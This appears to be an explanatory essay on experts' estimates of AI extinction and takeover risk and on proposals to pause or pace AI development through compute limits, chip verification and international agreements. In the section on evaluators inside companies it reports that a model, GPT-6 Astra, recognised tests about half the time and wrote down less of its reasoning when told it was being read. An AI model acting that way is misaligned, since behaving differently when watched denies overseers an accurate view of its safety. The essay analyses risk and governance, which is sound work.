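In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he added that the risk from present models is low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also gives estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

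Geoffrey Hinton said in 2024 that the chance of human extinction within 30 years was 10 to 20 percent. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes older figures from Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun has put the risk of extinction below 0.01 percent. He thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover and is more worried about a few companies controlling what people read, according to TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster.

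| Who | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 median | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | None | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 median | Extinction | By 2100 | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 median | Extinction | By 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| LeCun | Extinction | None stated | None stated | below 0.01% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | None stated | 10–20% |
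| Hinton, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | None stated | about 10% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | None stated | over 10% |
| Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None stated | None stated | 20% |
| Amodei | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None stated | None stated | 10–25% |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | None stated | about 50% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as fast and easily as they can | about 50% |
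| Williams | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| MIRI | Extinction | None | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods | almost certain |

The 2022 medians of the AI experts and the superforecasters can be compared directly with each other, as can Hubinger's figure and Hinton's from 2026, but most of the other figures can't. Irving and Christiano both say about 50 percent, but many people could survive the takeover in Christiano's scenario. Christiano's figure also applies only to the fastest path, so it doesn't contradict his September estimate of 15 percent within three years. MIRI's figure applies only if superintelligence is built. Someone who shares MIRI's view but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the world will stop in time would put the overall risk at about 60 percent.

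The period an estimate covers also matters. If the yearly risk stays constant, a 10 percent risk over one decade becomes 27 percent over three decades, which is more than Hinton estimated in 2024. The 10 percent figure is consistent with his 2024 estimate only if he thinks most of the danger falls in the first decade.

Verbal descriptions of risk are even harder to compare. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. That month Christiano put the risk within a year at 4 percent, a figure many people would call low.

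In a recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. The survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a large cyberattack could cause that without killing anyone, so the result doesn't support the higher estimates.

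### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's estimate of roughly 5 percent is the product of these six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, developers can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
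| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Small changes to each probability can greatly change the combined probability. Raising every one by ten percentage points (with the last capped at 100 percent) would make the combined probability almost 13 percent, and lowering every one by ten points would make it 1.6 percent. Similarly, six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent, while six at 80 percent give 26 percent.

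The table also shows how much the progress of 2026 should change the estimate. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain, but keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, gets 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10 percent, which is close to Carlsmith's own revised total. Faster progress can therefore at most double the original figure, unless it also affects the later steps, for example by leaving less time to solve alignment.

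Setting out the argument's steps shows where people disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report put the overall probability of catastrophe over the same period at anywhere from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Nate Soares of MIRI). Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the arguments and find little consensus about the probability. They advise readers to treat such arguments as attempts to show that a catastrophe is plausible rather than very probable.

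### Too many steps, or too good a story

Carlsmith warns that adding steps tends to lower the final probability, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose that each of six steps is really 95 percent likely, so the total is 74 percent. A forecaster who doesn't like to sound so sure and gives each step 85 percent gets a total of only 38 percent.

Forecasters also go wrong if they forget that the steps share causes. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a catastrophe requires three steps. Each step has an 80 percent chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 20 percent chance if it is easy. The average chance of each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5 percent. The correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26 percent. Carlsmith's method avoids this error as long as forecasters fully imagine, when estimating each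 step, that the earlier ones have happened.

A single vivid story causes the opposite error, because every added detail makes the story less probable but can make it easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher probability, although an earthquake in California is only one possible cause of such a flood. The respondents who rated loss of control as more likely than AI catastrophes in general may have made the same mistake.

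Checking the details can correct for this. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* asks Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, about an AI-made plague. He points out that making a virus requires the right order, temperature and environment, and that one misplaced piece ruins the result. Otherwise, he says, designing drugs would be easy. His objection is a good reason to lower the probability of that scenario, but a weaker reason to lower the total probability, since an AI takeover might happen in some other way.

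A forecaster can use each method to check the other. If the six steps give 5 percent but the story seems 50 percent likely, at least one estimate is wrong, and the forecaster can look for the step where the two differ most.

### Can anyone estimate this at all?

Nobody can estimate the risk of a takeover by superintelligence from past cases, the way an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire, so Christiano calls any number for it a subjective opinion. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that unfalsifiable ones resemble religious arguments.

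Her objection is fair for estimates such as Irving's, which include no date or intermediate predictions, but less fair for forecasts that imply what people should see along the way, such as how often new models cheat.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods accepts that researchers' guesses are probably not reliable forecasts. It argues that the guesses still disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that every policy rests on a guess about the future anyway.

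Nine out of ten researchers invited to the 2024 survey did not respond. The roughly 760 people who put the risk at 10 percent or more were only 4 percent of those invited, so the survey alone can't prove that the whole field thinks this way. But it's unlikely that the result is mostly due to worried people being more likely to respond. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5 percent. This is evidence against bias, but it raises doubts about how expert the estimates are, because some came from people who had hardly considered the question.

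Who is surveyed can strongly affect the estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5 percent to nearly the same question before the event began. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who expect a disaster are more likely to choose a career trying to prevent one, so estimates from people in AI safety partly reflect who joins the field.

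Many of the best-known forecasters have worked together. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote a paper on AI safety at OpenAI in 2018, and Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Shared evidence is a good reason to agree, but people who learn from each other also share mistakes. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average forecast is only as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 20 forecasters is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

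Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models agree far more closely than researchers do, but this is probably because they learned from the same published estimates.

Forecasters have made large errors about AI in both directions. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. In 2016, Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. The underestimates of progress are a reason to raise the probability of the first step in Carlsmith's table, but they provide little evidence about whether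 the systems will escape control.

### What the numbers can decide

A rough estimate of the risk is enough for some decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. With 8.3 billion people alive, it saves an expected 83 million lives if the risk is 10 percent, and about 3 million if the risk is 0.4 percent. A superforecaster and a worried researcher should both want the safeguard, because even at the lower risk it costs roughly $30,000 per life saved, far less than governments often spend to prevent a death.

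They may disagree about a measure that does more harm. Suppose a long delay would halve the risk, but 50 million people would die whom new medicines would have saved. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if the risk is above 1.2 percent. That threshold lies between the superforecasters' median and the researchers' higher one, so the choice depends on whom one believes and on whether the delay really would halve the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent risk is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

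### Does the median expert think catastrophe is likely?

The median expert doesn't think a catastrophe is more than 50 percent likely. In the 2024 survey, 26 percent of researchers put the chance at 25 percent or more, so no more than 26 percent can have thought a catastrophe more likely than not.

Respondents estimated the overall risk, however, whereas the trajectory argument is about the risk on the default path. A researcher who puts the overall risk at 10 percent could still think disaster is more likely than not on that path, but only if they think the chance of staying on it is below 20 percent, because a 20 percent chance of staying and a 50 percent chance of disaster would already give an overall risk of 10 percent. Some respondents may be that confident of a change of course, but the surveys don't show that many are. When respondents were asked in 2024 which pace of AI development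 would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one.

These answers predate the attack on Hugging Face and METR's finding about Anthropic's pace. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers more recently, in early October 2026 (Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). About 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good, and fewer than 10 percent extremely bad. The sample is small and Cybernews didn't ask for the probability of a catastrophe, but the results suggest that most researchers take the danger seriously without thinking it the most likely outcome.

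## Could the course be changed?

An expert who puts the overall risk at 10 percent has already allowed for some chance that people will change course. That chance depends on whether there is a workable way to slow AI development, and on whether companies and governments could catch each other cheating. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep using today's chatbots even if developers stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow.

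### What the proposals would limit

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which needn't happen in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its own employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
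3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step has a precedent in banking, where some government supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Amodei committed Anthropic to it without waiting for competitors, and the company now works with embedded evaluators. The second step would need the government's help, because antitrust law can forbid competitors from jointly holding back their products. On the third step, The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China in the meantime, which Chinese officials may see as a reason not to cooperate.

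Evaluators inside a company can check whether it follows its own procedures, but they may be unable to tell whether a model is safe. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

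In his third Hinton Lecture, Christiano discussed remedies including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to slow down more sharply when it matters most. According to thezvi's summary of Christiano's interview with Patel, he called for a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

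MIRI's draft international agreement, by Scher and colleagues, goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the upper limit, so nobody could legally train a model on that scale again. The coalition would also ban some research, since better algorithms can improve models without more computing. The halt could last for decades.

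Other proposals would ban superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, asks for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that development should wait until superintelligence is demonstrably safe. But the statement doesn't define a consensus, and experts who give a 5 percent chance of disaster might disagree about whether that counts as safe. The ban could also become permanent if tests can't provide convincing evidence about very capable models. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a ban because no technical solution to the control problem is in sight.

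Daniel Kokotajlo's Plan A, described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is a compromise in which the United States and China would prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Research data centres would publish their training methods, and several companies in several countries could reach similar capabilities.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it | How they detect cheating |
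|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The rate of progress | Companies, then governments | Evaluators inside companies |
| Christiano | Frontier algorithmic progress | Companies under shared standards, then states | Transparency |
| MIRI | Large training runs and some research | A coalition led by the US and China | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers |
| Kokotajlo | Rapid progress from automated research | The US and China | Published records of research data centres |
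| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified |

### What inspectors can count

New chips are the easiest thing to count, because a frontier model needs thousands of specialised ones and only a few companies can make them. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, so an agreement between the two countries would cover most of it.

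Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. If the world had 10 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and inspectors located 99 percent of them, 100,000 would still be missing. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in a real training run, so the missing chips could do 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, enough to pass MIRI's upper limit in less than six hours.

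A cheater would still have to connect those chips and power them. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, enough to supply more than 50,000 American homes. Electricity companies would notice that, and satellites can photograph the buildings. Scher and colleagues would combine this evidence with intelligence work, whistleblower reports and inspections of suspicious sites. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Power records wouldn't reveal a cluster that small, because 16 chips use only about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars.

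Inspectors at a monitored data centre have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult, because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to report what the chips are doing, but these devices still have to be developed. Until then, inspectors would need constant physical access, and a government might fear that they were also stealing secrets.

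Nobody can count algorithms, and a researcher can carry a better training method in his head or send it in an email, so MIRI's plan relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research ban. This is also the main difficulty with Christiano's proposal, since the algorithmic progress he wants to pause is much harder to see from outside than a data centre. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, couldn't determine the pace of that progress precisely, and inspectors in a country that was hiding something would probably do worse.

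Jeremie Harris is a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on catastrophic AI risk for the US government. He says in an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped doesn't exist today. This is a serious problem for any agreement that has to work immediately, but less so for one that starts with the largest data centres, which are the hardest to hide.

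### How a compute limit wears away

A fixed limit on computing gets weaker as algorithms improve. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If *h* is the halving time in months, then after *t* months a training run at the limit is worth 2^(t/h) times as much as at the start:

| Time since the limit began | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 24 months |
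|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 times | 2 times |
| 4 years | 64 times | 4 times |
| 6 years | 512 times | 8 times |

In the faster case, after six years a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at today's efficiency, a hundred times the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B. The slower case shows what a research ban might achieve if it worked fairly well.

The limit on private chips has the same weakness. Sixteen H100s need about four years to do 10²⁴ operations. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, then after four years the same chips could get that result in 23 days. The limit would have to fall from 16 chips to a quarter of a chip to give the original protection.

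These figures probably exaggerate how fast the limit would erode. Researchers made the past gains while they could run ever larger experiments, and some of the gains only help large models. But the agreement would still have to lower its thresholds over time, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and each reduction would affect a larger number of ordinary computer users.

### Two precedents

Nuclear arms control had a similar problem. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which each could count by satellite. They didn't limit the warheads on each missile, so both sides added more to the missiles they had. A 1987 treaty banned a whole class of missiles and let each country station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, which shows that bitter rivals can accept permanent inspection.

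The comparison with nuclear missiles fails in several ways. Missiles have no civilian use, but the chips that can train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software. A good idea could also make AI 64 times as powerful, which isn't true of missiles. And a few hidden missiles wouldn't have changed the nuclear balance much, but one hidden AI project might matter a great deal if the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage.

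Biologists have voluntarily paused research before. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers held off until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on precautions that let most of the work resume. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the experiments proved safe.

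Asilomar shows that a moratorium can end when people have met its conditions. But that moratorium lasted only months and affected a small field that relied on public grants, so the government could punish violators by cutting their funding. OpenAI and Anthropic alone, by contrast, have promised to spend about $1.65 trillion on computing. The biologists could also contain their experiments with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, while AI developers have no equally trusted form of containment. A March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models got over 30,000 signatures, but the leading companies did not pause.

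### What governments had done by December 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It could help with Amodei's first step, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Voluntary promises can also be fragile. Rodriguez notes that since 2025, OpenAI's own safety rules have allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection.

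The United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI after their September summit, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promise an exchange of views and a channel for reporting incidents, but do not mention the pace of AI development. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

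Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. The China specialist Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments must first make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to tell each other about. Another expert, Chris McGuire, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

The history of these talks supports his caution. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. But later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments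 in the spring of 2026, which suggests that officials can change their minds quickly when a model frightens them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in revenue in about eight minutes. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws make dangerous practices easier to notice but don't limit how fast AI is developed. Congress could override them, though Amodei opposes a broad override, according to thezvi.

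The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. These powers could delay a product, but the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, which is when the summer's attacks happened.

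| Measure | Binding? | Does it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No |
| US–China dialogue | No | No |
| California and New York laws | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only indirectly, by delaying or withdrawing a model |

The US government has already shown it can make a company switch models off. In 2026 it used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos, and according to Persuasion this forced Anthropic to disable both. But the order restricted who could use the models, and Anthropic kept developing newer versions.

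### What slowing down would cost

A delay would make people wait longer for any benefits of better AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But a year's delay would save more people than that, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points or more. Anyone who worries about the risk is likely to think a year could do that, provided that people use it well.

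Some people who want rapid progress also have reason to support pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Nuclear power shows how haste might hold a technology back. American utilities were already cancelling reactors when the Three Mile Island plant had a partial meltdown in 1979, and the accident hardened opposition. Builders didn't start work on another new US reactor until 2013. An AI disaster could provoke a similar reaction. This is a good argument for avoiding accidents, but it supports pacing only if slower development makes them less likely.

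A country that slows down alone gives an advantage to those that don't. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States might be able to pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China agreed to pause together, they might have a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless they also enforced the agreement on the rest of the world. Their coalition would use sanctions and export controls and, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project, possibly through sabotage or an attack. Enforcement therefore carries some of the risk of war that the agreement is meant to reduce.

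The amount of effective training developers can afford could also jump suddenly when the limits end. Suppose a limit lasts four years, the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, and chips get 30 percent cheaper each year. On the day the limit ends, a developer could buy about 270 times as much effective training for the same money as when it began. If the halving takes 24 months, the figure is about 17. Governments could raise the limit in small steps, but they wouldn't have time to do so if the agreement collapsed. Under Kokotajlo's plan, the parties would respond to a collapse by destroying the computing capacity they had built since the agreement began, for example with kill switches controlled by the rival. Each side would then need great confidence that the other couldn't trigger the switches by mistake or as a weapon.

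Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A $20 million audit costs Anthropic about 0.03 percent of its annual revenue, but it would cost a start-up that takes in $100 million a year a fifth of its revenue. A ban on larger training runs would leave today's leaders with the best models. Amodei himself counts it as a benefit of coordinated pacing that companies would keep their commercial advantage. Regulators could exempt small developers, as California does for many duties, and a limit on only the most advanced models would give other developers a chance to catch up.

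Whoever enforces the limits would gain power too. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that states have always taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, and he expects the United States to do the same with AI. He takes the security risks seriously but fears that intelligence agencies or political appointees could end up controlling frontier AI. Officials who can inspect every data centre and decide who may train a model could abuse that power or keep the best systems for themselves. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could lead to authoritarian rule in some ways, though they think the current course could do so in more. Mutual inspections by rival governments help guard against secret projects, but they do less to protect citizens when both governments want more control over their own people.

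### Could safety measures make a disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a stranger objection. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Someone who gives her chalk lets her climb higher before she does, which turns a broken ankle into a fatal accident. In the same way, if a serious AI failure is certain, safeguards that postpone it may mean that it happens to a more powerful system. The argument has four premises:

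1. A serious failure will happen. (They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

An optimist can reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices. They also argue that each step towards near-perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Using AI for defence doesn't fully solve the problem, since a brief period in which attack is stronger could be enough for a catastrophe. Others reply that people could limit the damage from a failure or learn from it.

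The argument depends heavily on how likely an early accident is to stop AI development for good. Suppose that without safeguards, an early accident kills 10,000 people. Safeguards prevent that accident but leave some chance of a later one that kills 10 million. If the early accident would certainly have stopped development, safeguards reduce expected deaths only if the chance of the later accident is below 0.1 percent. But if the early accident has only a 10 percent chance of stopping development, and the later one is otherwise certain to follow, expected deaths without safeguards are 10,000 plus 90 percent of 10 million, or about 9 million. Safeguards then reduce expected deaths as long as they keep the chance of the later accident below about 90 percent.

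The argument also applies more to some proposals than to others. It applies best to safeguards that let developers keep building more powerful systems, such as Amodei's pacing. MIRI's limits would cap capability, so if they held, they would delay a failure without AI becoming more powerful in the meantime. But AI could still become more powerful before a failure if the limits wore away unnoticed.

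Harris expects the world to learn from a disaster. He imagines an AI incident that cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million, after which Trump and Xi meet to arrange a halt. He considers a formal treaty impossible because the Senate would have to ratify it. That obstacle may be smaller than he thinks, since the 1972 missile freeze needed only ordinary majorities in Congress. But each side would still need a way to check that the other had stopped, and the devices and inspectors for that take time to prepare. He and his brother Edouard therefore want the United States to get its enforcement tools ready before the disaster.
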